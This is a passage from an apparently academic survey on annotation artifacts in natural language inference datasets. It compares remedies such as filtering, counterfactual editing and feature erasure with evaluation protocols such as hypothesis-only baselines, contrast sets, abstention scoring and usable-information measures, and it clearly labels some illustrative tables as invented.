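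Filtering can also badly hurt performance, as Reif and Schwartz's low score after filtering ANLI shows. On WinoGrande, Swayamdipta and colleagues found that a model trained on only the most ambiguous 17% of examples did no better than chance. Replacing a tenth of those examples with easy ones was enough for training to work. Gardner and colleagues add that filtering could remove a word like "nobody" almost entirely, leaving a model with few examples to learn its use from.

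Another danger is that mislabelled examples look hard. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a classifier to find labelling errors, and it flagged about 15,000 SNLI examples. In a sample they checked, 76% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or unclear, compared with 4% of the others. Methods that train against a biased model face the same problem. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) uses a weak model to find shortcuts without specifying them in advance, and reports that the examples this model gets confidently wrong are mostly hard to learn. These include both counterexamples to a shortcut and mislabelled examples. The paper also finds a trade-off between accuracy on familiar data and robustness on unfamiliar data.

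### Editing examples to change the label

Instead of discarding data, researchers can add edited copies of examples. Gardner and colleagues worked out when such edits would remove single-word correlations. In a task with two labels, let p be the share of examples containing a word that are positive, and let s be the edit sensitivity, the probability that an edit changes the label. If the word itself stays in place, its new positive share is

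p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

Suppose 80 of 100 reviews with "amazing" are positive. If the edits change half of the labels in each group, 40 of the positive reviews stay positive and 10 negative ones become positive, so the edited set is balanced. If every edit changes the label, only 20 of the edited reviews are positive, which reverses the skew. The practical advice is therefore to change the label about half the time for each feature edited. With three labels, the fraction is two thirds, provided the new labels are split evenly between the other two.

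The full proposition also allows two other ways to achieve balance, but neither is much use. One is to start with unbiased data, and the other is to flip every feature in every example, which would mean adding every missing word to every text.

The proof assumes that the words in a text, the choice of which ones to edit and the chance of a label change are independent. Gardner and colleagues call these assumptions very strong and say that human edits can't realistically meet them. For example, someone making a positive review negative will probably change "amazing" rather than "the". If editors keep adding the same word to produce a given label, they can create an artifact in data that had none. The result works better as a guideline for monitoring edits than as a guarantee.

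Gardner and colleagues measured edit sensitivity in existing edits to two datasets. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about paragraphs, the median sensitivity was 0.429, and almost no word in the edited questions was significantly linked to an answer. In IMDb, a set of film reviews, the median was 1.00, and the edited reviews were about as skewed as the originals, but in the opposite direction. Training a model on the original and edited reviews together could still cancel the skew.

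However, balanced word counts don't guarantee better generalisation. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) compared three training sets for RoBERTa-base. The first had 1,700 SNLI examples plus edited versions of them, 8,300 in total. The second had 8,300 unedited SNLI examples, and the third had only the 1,700 originals. On MultiNLI, the model trained on the first set did better than the one trained on the originals alone, but no better than the one trained on the unedited set of the same size.

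One stress test adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which doesn't change the correct label. Models trained on the edited set did worse on it than models trained on either of the other sets. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. The edited set was also less varied, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the unedited set. Huang and colleagues see no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data if an edit takes as long as writing a new example, though they still consider edits useful for testing.

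The lack of variety may be part of the problem. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) used a language model to rewrite film reviews more freely. Sentiment classifiers did better on unfamiliar data when trained on these rewrites than on minimal edits, although the rewrites still had to resemble the originals fairly closely.

Language models have also made editing much cheaper. In December 2025, Román Jaimes selected 14,631 SNLI examples containing word pairs strongly linked to a label. GPT-5 mini edited each premise to change the label and left the hypothesis unchanged. Two models had to approve every edit. A word pair such as "nobody is" then appeared equally often with contradiction and entailment.

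Román Jaimes trained ELECTRA-Small first on SNLI and then on the original examples and their edited versions. The share of pairs in which the model labelled both versions correctly rose from 63.5% to 81.0%, but its accuracy on SNLI fell from 89.4% to 84.1%. When he mixed in an equal number of ordinary SNLI examples, drawing new ones for each pass, the share rose by the same amount and SNLI accuracy fell only to 88.4%.

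The 468 test pairs came from the same process as the training pairs, so they can't measure how well the model would do on text from other sources. None of the edited premises had a neutral label, in training or testing, so the model may have improved partly by answering "neutral" less often. A test on SICK or edits written by people would be more informative.

### Balancing or erasing a single feature

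The remedies so far act on many cues at once. Joshi and colleagues studied one feature at a time to see whether such remedies affect irrelevant and necessary features differently. Their irrelevant feature was a pair of exclamation marks added to MultiNLI hypotheses, and their necessary feature was word overlap.

For each feature, they divided the examples into two groups and balanced the labels within each. For overlap, the premise contained more than 80% of the hypothesis's words in one group and less than 20% in the other. They trained RoBERTa-large on one group and tested it on both. Accuracy was similar across groups for the exclamation marks, but a model trained on high-overlap examples did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments, even though overlap had not predicted the label in training.

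High-overlap and low-overlap pairs require different knowledge. A high-overlap pair may depend on knowing that "whole week" means "entire week", while a low-overlap pair may depend on knowing that northern Canada is cold. The model had seen no examples of the second kind, so its failure shows that balancing a necessary feature can't replace examples of the different ways it combines with other features, but doesn't show that balancing did harm.

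In another experiment, they erased each feature from the model's internal representation. They trained a simple classifier to detect the feature, used a projection to remove the information the classifier relied on, and repeated this until the feature was hard to detect. Erasing the exclamation marks barely changed accuracy. Erasing overlap took about 300 rounds and sharply reduced accuracy on the high-overlap pairs without entailment, the group this kind of debiasing affected most.

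Balancing the data, by contrast, left overlap in the model's representation. A classifier could detect it with 90.5% accuracy after ordinary training and 91.5% after training on balanced data. A model needs to represent "not" to understand "not good", so a classifier can still detect the word even if it no longer predicts a label. Debiasing methods should therefore not be judged by whether they remove a necessary feature from the model.

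These experiments support the causal-role view that the two kinds of feature should be treated differently, although few of SNLI's own cues are as clearly irrelevant as the added exclamation marks.

### Models that nobody trains on NLI data

All of these studies trained models with at most a few hundred million parameters on labelled examples. Many people now prompt a much larger language model instead, perhaps with a few worked examples, so they have no NLI training set to filter, reweight or edit.

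Joshi and colleagues suggested in 2022 that large models could avoid dataset bias, because they already represent many linguistic constructions well and need few labelled examples. They didn't test the idea, and the results on prompted models are less reassuring. GPT-3 relied much less on MultiNLI's premises when Elazar and colleagues gave it nine worked examples. If it had picked up cues from those examples, balancing them might help, and this would be easy to try.

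The remedies still matter to anyone who trains a small classifier to save on running costs. They could also matter to developers who include NLI datasets in the mix of tasks used to train a language model to follow instructions. Researchers could test this by training two copies of the same large model, one on a mix with the original NLI data and one on the same mix with a filtered or edited version. They could then compare the two on SNLI and on datasets built in other ways, but none of the studies here did this.

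## Evaluation protocols if the regularities are defects

On the removal view, part of a model's accuracy on SNLI may come from cues such as "nobody". An evaluator therefore has to estimate how much the cues could have contributed and then test the model on examples where they don't help.

### A trained baseline beside every score

Evaluators should first compare a model's accuracy with that of a hypothesis-only baseline. Feng and colleagues specify training this baseline from scratch on examples with the premise removed. Training matters because a model can exploit patterns peculiar to SNLI, such as the link between "cat" and contradiction, only after it has seen labelled hypotheses from the dataset.

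The baseline should also be about as capable as the model it is compared with. On SNLI, Feng and colleagues' BERT model scored about three points higher from the hypothesis alone than fastText did. If an evaluator compares a large language model with a bag-of-words baseline, part of the gap may come from cues in the hypothesis that only the larger model can pick up.

Many newer benchmarks have only a test set, which leaves no data to train a baseline on. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes a solution for benchmarks that ask questions about images. The designer divides the test set into k parts, trains a probe on the text of all but one part, and has it answer the questions in the part left out. Repeating this for each part gives a score for the whole benchmark and a bias score for each question. The usual check, giving an existing model the questions without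 the images, misses patterns that a model could learn only from the test set. The same method would work for NLI, with hypotheses in place of questions.

The hypothesis-only baseline shows how high a score is possible without the premise, but it can't detect cues that combine both sentences or show that the full-input model uses the cues the baseline finds.

### Scores on the Hard subset

The evaluator then reports the model's accuracy separately on the Easy examples, which the baseline got right, and the Hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues released their Hard subsets of SNLI and MultiNLI for this purpose and recommended using them alongside the full test sets.

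A Hard score shows where a model improves on the baseline, but not where it does worse. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of AI models that judge where another AI agent went wrong, therefore counts both:

accuracy of the model − accuracy of the baseline = gains − losses

Gains are the share of all test examples that the model gets right and the baseline gets wrong, and losses are the reverse. For DIIN on SNLI, the gains are 0.33 × 72.7, or 24.0 points, and the losses are 0.67 × (100 − 93.4), or 4.4 points. The difference of 19.6 points matches the gap between DIIN's accuracy of 86.5% and the baseline's 67.0%, apart from rounding.

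Hard examples can have artifacts of their own, as Gururangan and colleagues acknowledged when they introduced the subset. Suppose "no" appears in 100 test hypotheses, of which 80 are contradictions, 10 are neutral and 10 are entailments, and the baseline labels all of them contradictions. Only the 20 it gets wrong are Hard, so no Hard example with "no" in its hypothesis is a contradiction. A model that leans slightly towards contradiction when the hypothesis contains "no" will score lower there than on balanced data. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing artifacts across labels instead of eliminating them. Here the evaluator could keep 10 examples with each label.

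Dropping the Easy examples would also drop some sound inferences. For example, if something is true of a dog, it is true of some animal, and a model should make this inference even though the word "animal" also predicts the label.

The Hard subset also depends on the baseline that defined it. Gururangan and colleagues' fastText classifier leaves 33% of SNLI's test set as Hard, Feng and colleagues' BERT model leaves 30%, and Tsuchiya's Naive Bayes classifier leaves 37%. Scores on these subsets aren't comparable, so an evaluator should either use the released subset or say which baseline produced the split.

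Labelling mistakes are also more common in the Hard subset. Suppose 4% of a test set's labels are wrong and the baseline predicts the wrong label for a third of those examples. The rest, about 2.7% of the test set, end up in the Hard subset. If that subset is a third of the test set, about 8% of its labels are wrong, and a perfect model would score about 92% on it.

### Word counts in the test set

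To find which words carry the cues, an evaluator can apply Gardner and colleagues' significance test to the hypotheses in the test set. But test sets are often too small for it to find much. A word that occurs in one of every 200 hypotheses appears about 2,750 times in SNLI's training data but only about 50 times in its test set of roughly 10,000 pairs. With the cut-off of 4.96 that applies to SNLI's full vocabulary, the word counts as an artifact in the training data if at least 38% of its occurrences share a label, compared with 66% in the test set. The evaluator should therefore run the significance test on the training data as well.

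It also helps to report how much a word is worth to someone who would otherwise guess. Suppose there are three equally common labels, the word occurs n times in N hypotheses, and a share p̂ of those occurrences have the same label. The gain in accuracy is then

gain = (n/N) × (p̂ − 1/3)

The table applies this to Román Jaimes's counts from the SNLI training data, treating each occurrence as a separate hypothesis.

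| Word pair | Share of hypotheses | Share in contradictions | Gain over guessing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody is | 0.3% | 100% | 0.22 |
| is sleeping | 0.7% | 86% | 0.36 |
| in the | 6.0% | 42% | 0.52 |
| man is | 10.3% | 36% | 0.27 |

"In the" adds more to a score than "is sleeping" because it is so common. Supporters of removal can therefore answer the complaint that the test flags uninformative words, because a weak cue in a common phrase can raise a score as much as a strong cue in a rare one. The gains from different phrases can't simply be added up, since one hypothesis may contain several of them.

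### Contrast sets and consistency

Unlike word counts, which describe a dataset, contrast sets test whether a model changes its answer when it should. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova et al., 2020) proposed that dataset builders make small edits to examples from their own test set that usually change the correct label. In one dataset, a system has to decide whether a sentence is true of two photographs. One sentence correctly describes two chow dogs face to face, and changing the dogs to cats in the sentence makes it false.

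A small edit leaves most of the original cues in place. A model that follows those cues will tend to give the same answer before and after the edit, and if the label has changed, one of the two answers must be wrong. The main measure is consistency:

consistency = sets in which the model gets every example right / all sets

For NLI, the evaluator can edit the premise and leave the hypothesis unchanged, as Srikanth and Rudinger did. If every edit changes the label, a hypothesis-only classifier has a consistency of zero.

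Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, not including SNLI or MultiNLI. For four of the ten, researchers who had not written the edits answered at least 100 original examples and their edited versions. The scores are percentages, and the consistency figures are for the models.

| Dataset | Task | Model, original | Model, edited | Consistency | People, original | People, edited |
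|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Whether an opinion supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Quoref | Reading comprehension | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES | Reading comprehension | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

People scored 6.8 points lower on the edited Quoref questions than on the originals, so part of the model's 15-point drop there probably occurred because the edited questions are harder. On the other three datasets, people did almost as well on the edited examples. For most datasets, an edit took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples. Gardner and colleagues advise against checking a model's answers while writing edits, because this steers the edits towards that model's weaknesses.

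Consistency is hard to interpret alone because it depends on accuracy. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, consider n pairs of examples and a model that gets a of the 2n answers right. The number of fully correct pairs, c, can't exceed a/2. If the right answers were scattered at random, the probability of each value of c would be

P(c | a) = C(n, c) × C(n − c, a − 2c) × 2^(a − 2c) / C(2n, a)

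where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c items from n. The numerator counts the ways to choose the fully correct pairs, then the half-correct ones, and then which half is right. The denominator counts all the ways to place a right answers. A model's relative consistency is the total probability of all values up to and including its own c.

If one model gets 130 answers and 45 pairs right on a set of 100 pairs, and another gets 150 answers and 55 pairs right, the second is better on both counts. But scattering each model's correct answers at random would give about 42 correct pairs for the first and 56 for the second, so the first model's relative consistency is 93.0% and the second's is 37.1%.

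Gardner and colleagues report almost the same raw consistency for the ROPES model (17.6%) and a grammatical parser (17.3%). Johnson and Marasović calculate a relative consistency of 97.8% for the ROPES model and nearly zero for the parser. The parser had to attach a phrase such as "with great urgency" to either the verb or the noun before it, and its choice hardly ever changed after an edit. A system that never changes its answer gets one example right in each pair, for an accuracy of 50% and a consistency of zero. We would therefore expect low relative consistency from a model that follows cues.

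High relative consistency is weaker evidence of understanding. The formula assumes that all examples are equally hard, but both versions of an easy example tend to be easy, which raises consistency above the level expected by chance. Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets can reveal a failure but can't confirm that a model has the right ability, because nobody can write every edit. Edits can also introduce new word cues, so the evaluator should run a bag-of-words classifier on the edited examples too.

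### Data collected another way

An evaluator can also test the model on a dataset that other researchers built with a different method. Linzen (2020) points out in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* that when researchers split one dataset at random, almost any correlation in the training set also holds in the test set. A model can then score higher by treating "not" as a sign of contradiction, even though "the man is awake" entails "the man is not sleeping".

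Linzen recommends testing models on benchmarks that nobody trains on and using a separate dataset to teach them the task. Experts would write controlled test examples that capture how a competent reader should answer, without targeting any particular model. Researchers would also report accuracy for each linguistic phenomenon, since a model with a mediocre average can still handle some phenomena well. According to Linzen, BERT's sensitivity to word order varies widely with its random starting weights, so anyone who fine-tunes a model should train several copies and report the spread. Gardner and colleagues, in their paper on competency problems, also suggest collecting training and test data by different processes.

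The second dataset may share the first one's cues. SNLI and MultiNLI do, so a model trained on either is better tested on SICK or on sentence pairs found by a search program. A low score on the second dataset could also come from an unfamiliar genre or a different understanding of the labels. Bowman and Dahl (2021) warn in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that experts who write tests tend to focus on phenomena that researchers already study. They consider expert-written tests useful for diagnosing specific failures but unsuitable as a general benchmark.

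The following results are invented to show what a full report might look like for two models and one test set. The contrast set has 500 pairs in which only the premise and the label change.

| Measure (%) | Hypothesis-only baseline | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test set | 67 | 88 | 86 |
| Easy examples | 100 | 96 | 90 |
| Hard examples | 0 | 72 | 78 |
| Gains over the baseline | – | 24 | 26 |
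| Losses against the baseline | – | 3 | 7 |
| Contrast set, accuracy | 42 | 70 | 76 |
| Contrast set, consistency | 0 | 44 | 62 |
| Consistency expected if right answers were scattered at random | 18 | 49 | 58 |
| Dataset built another way | 36 | 55 | 61 |

Model A has the higher overall accuracy, but a supporter of removal would prefer model B. Model A's consistency is lower than it would be if its errors were scattered at random, which suggests that it often repeats an answer after the premise has changed. Model B's losses also matter, because it fails on 7% of the test set where the cues point to the right label.

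### Filtering the test set

Some dataset builders publish only the examples that a chosen model gets wrong, instead of reporting a separate Hard score. Bowman and Dahl object that this kind of adversarial filtering rewards models for being different from the filter, whether or not they are better. Suppose the builders start with 1,000 examples and keep the 200 that the filter model gets wrong. The filter model scores zero on those 200, and a model that also gets 200 of the original 1,000 wrong, but not the same 200, scores higher.

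| Model | Errors on all 1,000 | Errors on the 200 kept | Accuracy before filtering (%) | Accuracy after filtering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter model | 200 | 200 | 80 | 0 |
| An improved version of it | 150 | 150 | 85 | 25 |
| A weaker, unrelated model | 300 | 60 | 70 | 70 |

The improved model makes only mistakes that the filter model also made, so filtering removes nearly all of its successes from the test. The weaker model makes different mistakes, and filtering removes most of those. Bowman and Dahl add that filtering can stop a test from covering whole skills that the task requires, because the filter model has already mastered them.

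This criticism has some experimental support. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applied AFLite to test data with 18 different filter models. Stronger filters lowered the evaluated models' scores more. In smaller experiments on ANLI and AdversarialQA, for which people wrote examples to fool a particular model, the examples were disproportionately hard for that model.

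The model that writers try to fool may also affect what a dataset covers. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, classified the reasoning needed for 3,200 ANLI examples. Numerical reasoning mattered in 40.8% of examples from the first round, 38.5% from the second and 20.3% from the third. Writers were trying to fool a BERT model in the first round, and stronger models trained on the earlier rounds in the third. Williams and colleagues argue that later models had learned to handle numbers, so writers could no longer fool them that way. But most of the drop came in the third round, which also introduced texts from outside Wikipedia, and this change of sources could explain much of it.

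### Benchmarks solved within two years

Schwartz and Stanovsky base their arms-race argument on several filtered benchmarks that models essentially solved within a year or two. They report that scores rose from 47% to 93% on HellaSWAG, from 59% to 86% on its predecessor SWAG, and from 69% to 92% on αNLI, where a system picks the best explanation for two observations. On DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, the F1 score rose from 47 to 88.

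Some of the starting scores were low because of the filtering. *HellaSwag* (2019) used BERT-Large as its filter model, so BERT's initial score of 47% was low partly because the filtering had removed examples that were easy for BERT. The rise to 93% therefore exaggerates how much models improved. *SWAG* filtered its examples with classifiers that received only part of the input or used simple rules, and BERT, which received all of it, soon did well. Feng and colleagues suggest that such filtering may make a dataset just hard enough for the filter models to fail on it. BERT could have succeeded by using cues that the filters missed, by understanding the texts better, or both.

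DROP is more informative because it also has a contrast set. The MTMSN model scored 79.9 on the original questions but 54.2 on the edited ones, and its consistency was 39.0%. Crowdworkers' questions about the order of events usually followed the order of the paragraph, and when Gardner and colleagues changed that order, the model scored 47.3. So a good part of its original score probably depended on patterns in the dataset. But 54.2 is higher than the 47 that the first models scored on the original questions, so unless the edited questions are easier, some of the progress was real. To separate real progress from reliance on dataset patterns in the other benchmarks, researchers would have to run the older and newer models on contrast sets and compare their partial-input scores.

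### Criteria for a sound benchmark

Bowman and Dahl would rather repair ordinary test sets than replace them with adversarial ones. They propose four criteria. The first is validity, which means that a system's clear lead over another on a benchmark should be strong evidence that it is better at the task. A valid benchmark must cover the full range of relevant language. It may contain artifacts, but not so many that a system could approach human scores without the abilities the benchmark is meant to test. This is less strict than requiring that no word be informative. A hypothesis-only score of 70% on SNLI could be acceptable by this standard, provided that cues combining both sentences don't raise a model's score much further.

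They also ask for reliable labels. They cite a finding that 20% of examples across several entailment datasets are significantly ambiguous, and suggest either discarding such examples or having models predict the distribution of people's answers.

Third, a benchmark needs enough examples to detect the differences that matter. A few thousand are usually enough to detect a rise from 80% to 81%. A rise from 98% to 98.1% removes the same proportion of errors, but detecting it takes about a hundred times as many examples. SNLI's Hard subset has about 3,300 examples, so DIIN's 72.7% has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The contrast set for the parser has only 150 pairs, so the parser's consistency of 17.3% could be off by six points.

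The last criterion is that a benchmark should not favour socially biased systems. Bowman and Dahl recommend separate bias tests alongside the main score. They note that SuperGLUE, a collection of language tasks, already required such a test, but most papers reporting SuperGLUE results left it out.

Bowman and Dahl see promise in improving validity by starting with crowdsourced data and having experts add examples, as in a contrast set. They think researchers can make a test set from the same source as the training data good enough, while Linzen doesn't trust such a test set. An evaluator can report, in one table, scores on a test set from that source and on one from elsewhere.

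### A current example: SEA-NLI

*SEA-NLI*, a 2026 dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, tries to limit artifacts through writing rules and filtering. GPT-5.2 wrote the sentences under rules that banned simple negations in contradictions, hedging words such as "might" in neutral hypotheses, and large differences in length. An example passed only if a bag-of-words classifier and DeBERTa, a model trained for NLI, both got it wrong. GPT-5.2 rewrote the rejected examples, which then went through the filter again. Only 2.07% of the candidates passed the first round, and the process ended after four rounds. The final 2,160 pairs form a "normal" set, which passed without rewriting, and a "hard" set, which needed it.

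The hypothesis-only scores of 21% to 29% came from Gemma 3 and a version of it adapted to Southeast Asian languages. The builders prompted both models without training them on the task and report no classifier trained on the hypotheses alone. The scores therefore can't rule out patterns specific to the dataset.

Scores below 33.3% are also less surprising than they look. The measure is an F1 score averaged over the labels. If the three labels are equally common, a model that always answers "neutral" has a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1 for that label, so

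F1 for neutral = 2 × (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 + 1) = 0.5

On the normal set, where the labels are balanced, a model that always answers neutral would have an F1 of 50% for neutral and zero for the other two labels, for an average of 16.7%. The models scored 21% to 24% on this set, about what one would expect if they usually answered neutral, which is a sensible answer when there is no premise. They could have done so whether or not the hypotheses contained artifacts.

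Two simple rules in the same study do find patterns. One labels the longest hypotheses entailments, the shortest neutral and the rest contradictions. It scored 51.0% before filtering, 39.0% on the normal set and 54.0% on the hard set. The hard-set score is more than twice what the Gemma models scored on that set's English hypotheses, and the builders attribute it to a surplus of entailments there. A classifier trained on the hypotheses could exploit that surplus too, so scores on the hard set should be compared with the score from always choosing its most common label, not with 33.3%. The other rule, which uses the overlap between premise and hypothesis, scored 54.1% on the normal set, only three points lower than before filtering.

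A better check would be to train a probe on the hypotheses in most of the dataset and test it on the rest, as *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* recommends for image questions. All the hypotheses for one premise, and their translations, would have to stay together in either the training or the test data. In the normal set, each premise has one hypothesis for each label, so a probe trained on two of them might infer the third's label by elimination. With only 2,160 pairs, the probe could miss weak cues, but it could still learn the strong ones.

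## Evaluation protocols if the regularities are natural

On the natural-property view, a good NLI system has default expectations, as a reader does, and drops them when the premise gives reason to. Schwartz and Stanovsky propose three changes that bear on evaluation: letting models abstain or ask for clarification, giving them few or no labelled training examples, and building larger test sets. Other protocols follow from the view, though its defenders have not proposed them, and one comes from researchers who study why people disagree about labels.

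### Letting a model abstain

Most NLI tests require a model to label every example. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that this encourages reliance on word cues, because an uncertain model has "nothing to lose" by guessing. They suggest building datasets that include unanswerable questions, and designing models that abstain whenever they are unsure, even if the example has a clear answer. They expect such models to depend less on spurious correlations, but they don't test this.

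They also don't say how to score a model that abstains. The usual way is to report two figures:

coverage = examples answered / all examples

accuracy on answered examples = correct answers / examples answered

Suppose a model gives a confidence score with each of its answers on 100 examples, and the evaluator accepts only answers whose score is above a threshold. In the last two columns of this invented example, a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and an error loses one point or five, depending on the column.

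| Confidence required | Coverage (%) | Correct answers | Accuracy on answered (%) | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 48 | 96 | 46 | 38 |
| 0.6 | 80 | 72 | 90 | 64 | 32 |
| None | 100 | 80 | 80 | 60 | −20 |

Accuracy should be reported with coverage, because a model could otherwise score well by answering one easy question and skipping the rest. If a correct answer earns one point, an error loses c points and a skip earns zero, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 83% for c = 5. The model gets 24 of the 30 examples between the two thresholds right, or 80%, so it should skip them.

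This calculation helps with a tension in Schwartz and Stanovsky's position. They defend falling back on defaults but also say that abstaining or asking might be better, and they leave open how a model should recognise when an educated guess is reasonable. Whether a guess is reasonable depends partly on how much a wrong one would harm the user.

NLI already has a label for hypotheses that the premise leaves open, so "neutral" should count as an answer. Abstention is more useful when the pair has two readings. For example, the label for the sentences about boats sinking in the Pacific and the Atlantic depends on whether they describe the same boat.

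A confidence threshold works only if the model is less confident on examples where it should abstain. Schwartz and Stanovsky's classifier was 99.99% confident about the ambiguous film review, so no realistic threshold would have made it abstain. An evaluator should therefore include examples that people find ambiguous and check whether the model abstains more often on those than on clear ones.

### Few training examples, many test examples

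A model that never trains on SNLI has less opportunity to learn that "cat" is associated with the contradiction label. Schwartz and Stanovsky therefore suggest zero-shot testing, with no labelled examples, or few-shot testing, with a handful. As a rule of thumb, they would switch to these tests once the best trained models come close to human scores on a dataset. They acknowledge that a few examples can still carry cues and that models can pick up others from general text. On MultiNLI, GPT-3 became less sensitive to a change of premise after seeing nine worked examples, which adds to the first concern.

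*Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu et al., 2024) tested six Llama and Mistral models on five inference datasets. Without examples, the models did poorly on all but one dataset. A single example helped a great deal, and the gains levelled off at around ten. These were base models, not trained to follow instructions, so the examples may mostly have taught them the format and what the labels mean. To check, an evaluator could compare ordinary examples with examples whose usual cues point to the wrong label. If the models learned only the format and the label meanings, the two sets should help about equally.

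Schwartz and Stanovsky would spend the annotation budget on large test sets because these can detect smaller differences between models. The natural-property view gives a further reason, since a natural sample will contain few exceptions to a good default. Suppose 2% of examples go against the default and a model gets 70% of those right. A test set of 1,000 examples has only 20 exceptions, so the 70% could be off by 20 points in either direction. With 50,000 examples, the margin shrinks to about three points.

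### Test data from the intended use

If a correlation is acceptable because it exists in ordinary language, the test data should come from ordinary language too. This is an inference from the view, but Rogers, who defends curating data, would accept much of it. She argues that researchers should use a text collection only for what it represents. For example, articles shared on Reddit are suitable for studying Reddit users, but not the general population. She also wants dataset builders to document whose language they collected and why.

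Suppose a publisher wants software to check whether automatic summaries follow from their source articles. The evaluator would sample real articles and their summaries, and ask people who wrote neither to label the pairs. The evaluator should keep the labels at their natural frequencies. If 90% of summary sentences follow from the article, a program that always answers "entailment" scores 90%, so the evaluator should report that baseline and a separate accuracy for each label.

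The documentation should state where the texts came from and how the evaluator paired them, because pairing texts with a search program can introduce new cues. It should also give the date of the sample, since some defaults stop holding over time.

### What people guess from the hypothesis alone

Gururangan and colleagues' classifier labelled 67% of SNLI correctly from the hypothesis alone. Testing people the same way would show how much of this reflects expectations that readers share, but nobody appears to have published such a result for SNLI. Poliak and colleagues accept that guesses based on knowledge of the world might count as language understanding, but they think such guesses don't fit "the spirit of NLI", which in their view should depend on both sentences.

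In the experiment, people who have never seen SNLI would learn what the three labels mean, read hypotheses without their premises, and divide 100 points among the labels according to how likely each seems. They would give probabilities because, if asked only to name the label, they could sensibly answer that they can't tell. A second group would do the same after studying a few hundred labelled hypotheses.

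Suppose the label most popular with the untrained group is correct for 45% of items, and the label most popular with the trained group for 58%. Always choosing the most common label scores 34%, so the classifier's 67% is a 33-point advantage. People would get 11 of those points without training, and only these could count as shared defaults. They could learn another 13 from the dataset.

A model and people can get the same score while guessing differently, so the evaluator should also compare their answers on hypotheses that contain a particular word. People may well expect a contradiction when they see "nobody" but not when they see "cat". To find which label a model favors by default, the evaluator can pair each hypothesis with an uninformative premise such as "Something is happening" and compare the model's probabilities with people's.

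The participants must not know how the dataset was made. Someone who knows that workers had to write false captions could read "Nobody wears a cap" and guess the label by reasoning about the workers, which has little to do with how people normally read.

### How much the premise adds

A model that starts from a sensible default should still learn something from the premise. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, provide a way to measure how much. Their method suits this view because it measures the contributions of the hypothesis and premise separately, although they used it to look for artifacts.

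Let L(input) be the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability that a model trained on that kind of input gives to the correct label of a new example. Then

usable information in an input = L(nothing) − L(input)

information added by the premise = L(hypothesis) − L(hypothesis and premise)

The model that receives nothing learns only how common each label is. With three equally common labels, L(nothing) is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, which is also the most information any input could provide about the label.

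For example, assume that a model gives contradiction a probability of 0.88 and entailment 0.06 when it sees only a hypothesis with "sleeping". If the correct label is contradiction and the premise raises its probability to 0.97, the premise adds log₂(0.97/0.88), or 0.14 bits. If the correct label is entailment and the premise raises its probability to 0.9, the premise adds log₂(0.9/0.06), or 3.9 bits. The premise therefore adds the most information when it overturns the prediction the model made from the hypothesis alone.

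Ethayarajh and colleagues trained BERT-base on different parts of SNLI. The table gives the usable information in bits, and the last column averages the three labels with equal weight.

| Input | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences | 1.19 | 1.06 | 1.31 | 1.19 |
| Both sentences, words shuffled | 1.13 | 0.98 | 1.22 | 1.11 |
| Hypothesis alone | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
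| Premise alone | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.00 |

The premise adds about 0.62 bits (1.19 − 0.57), slightly more than the hypothesis provides by itself. The premise alone provides no information about the label, as expected when every premise came with one hypothesis for each label. On the removal view, the hypothesis alone should ideally provide close to zero bits, while on the natural-property view it should provide as many as people get from it. The points that people assign in the guessing experiment can be converted into bits with the same formula.

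These figures describe BERT-base, and another model might extract more information. They also don't show that BERT draws inferences. Shuffling the words removes only 0.07 bits, so most of what the premise adds doesn't depend on who did what to whom. Feng and colleagues built an altered SNLI by replacing each premise with the name of the label. In that dataset, the premise would add the full 1.58 bits without any inference.

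### Scoring against the spread of human answers

Readers don't always share a default. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) collected about 39 usable ratings for each of 496 sentence pairs from five datasets. Raters moved a slider to show how likely the hypothesis was, given the premise. If their disagreements were only noise, the ratings for a pair should cluster around one value. But 20% of the pairs had a substantial second cluster, and allowing for extra clusters generally predicted held-out ratings better. In one case, raters disagreed about whether swatting is necessarily forceful.

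Pavlick and Kwiatkowski propose scoring a model on how well its probabilities match the whole distribution of human answers, for example by cross-entropy. Their argument doesn't depend on artifacts, but a supporter of the natural-property view has good reason to adopt their proposal. If a model should reproduce people's expectations, its probabilities should also reflect how widely people share them.

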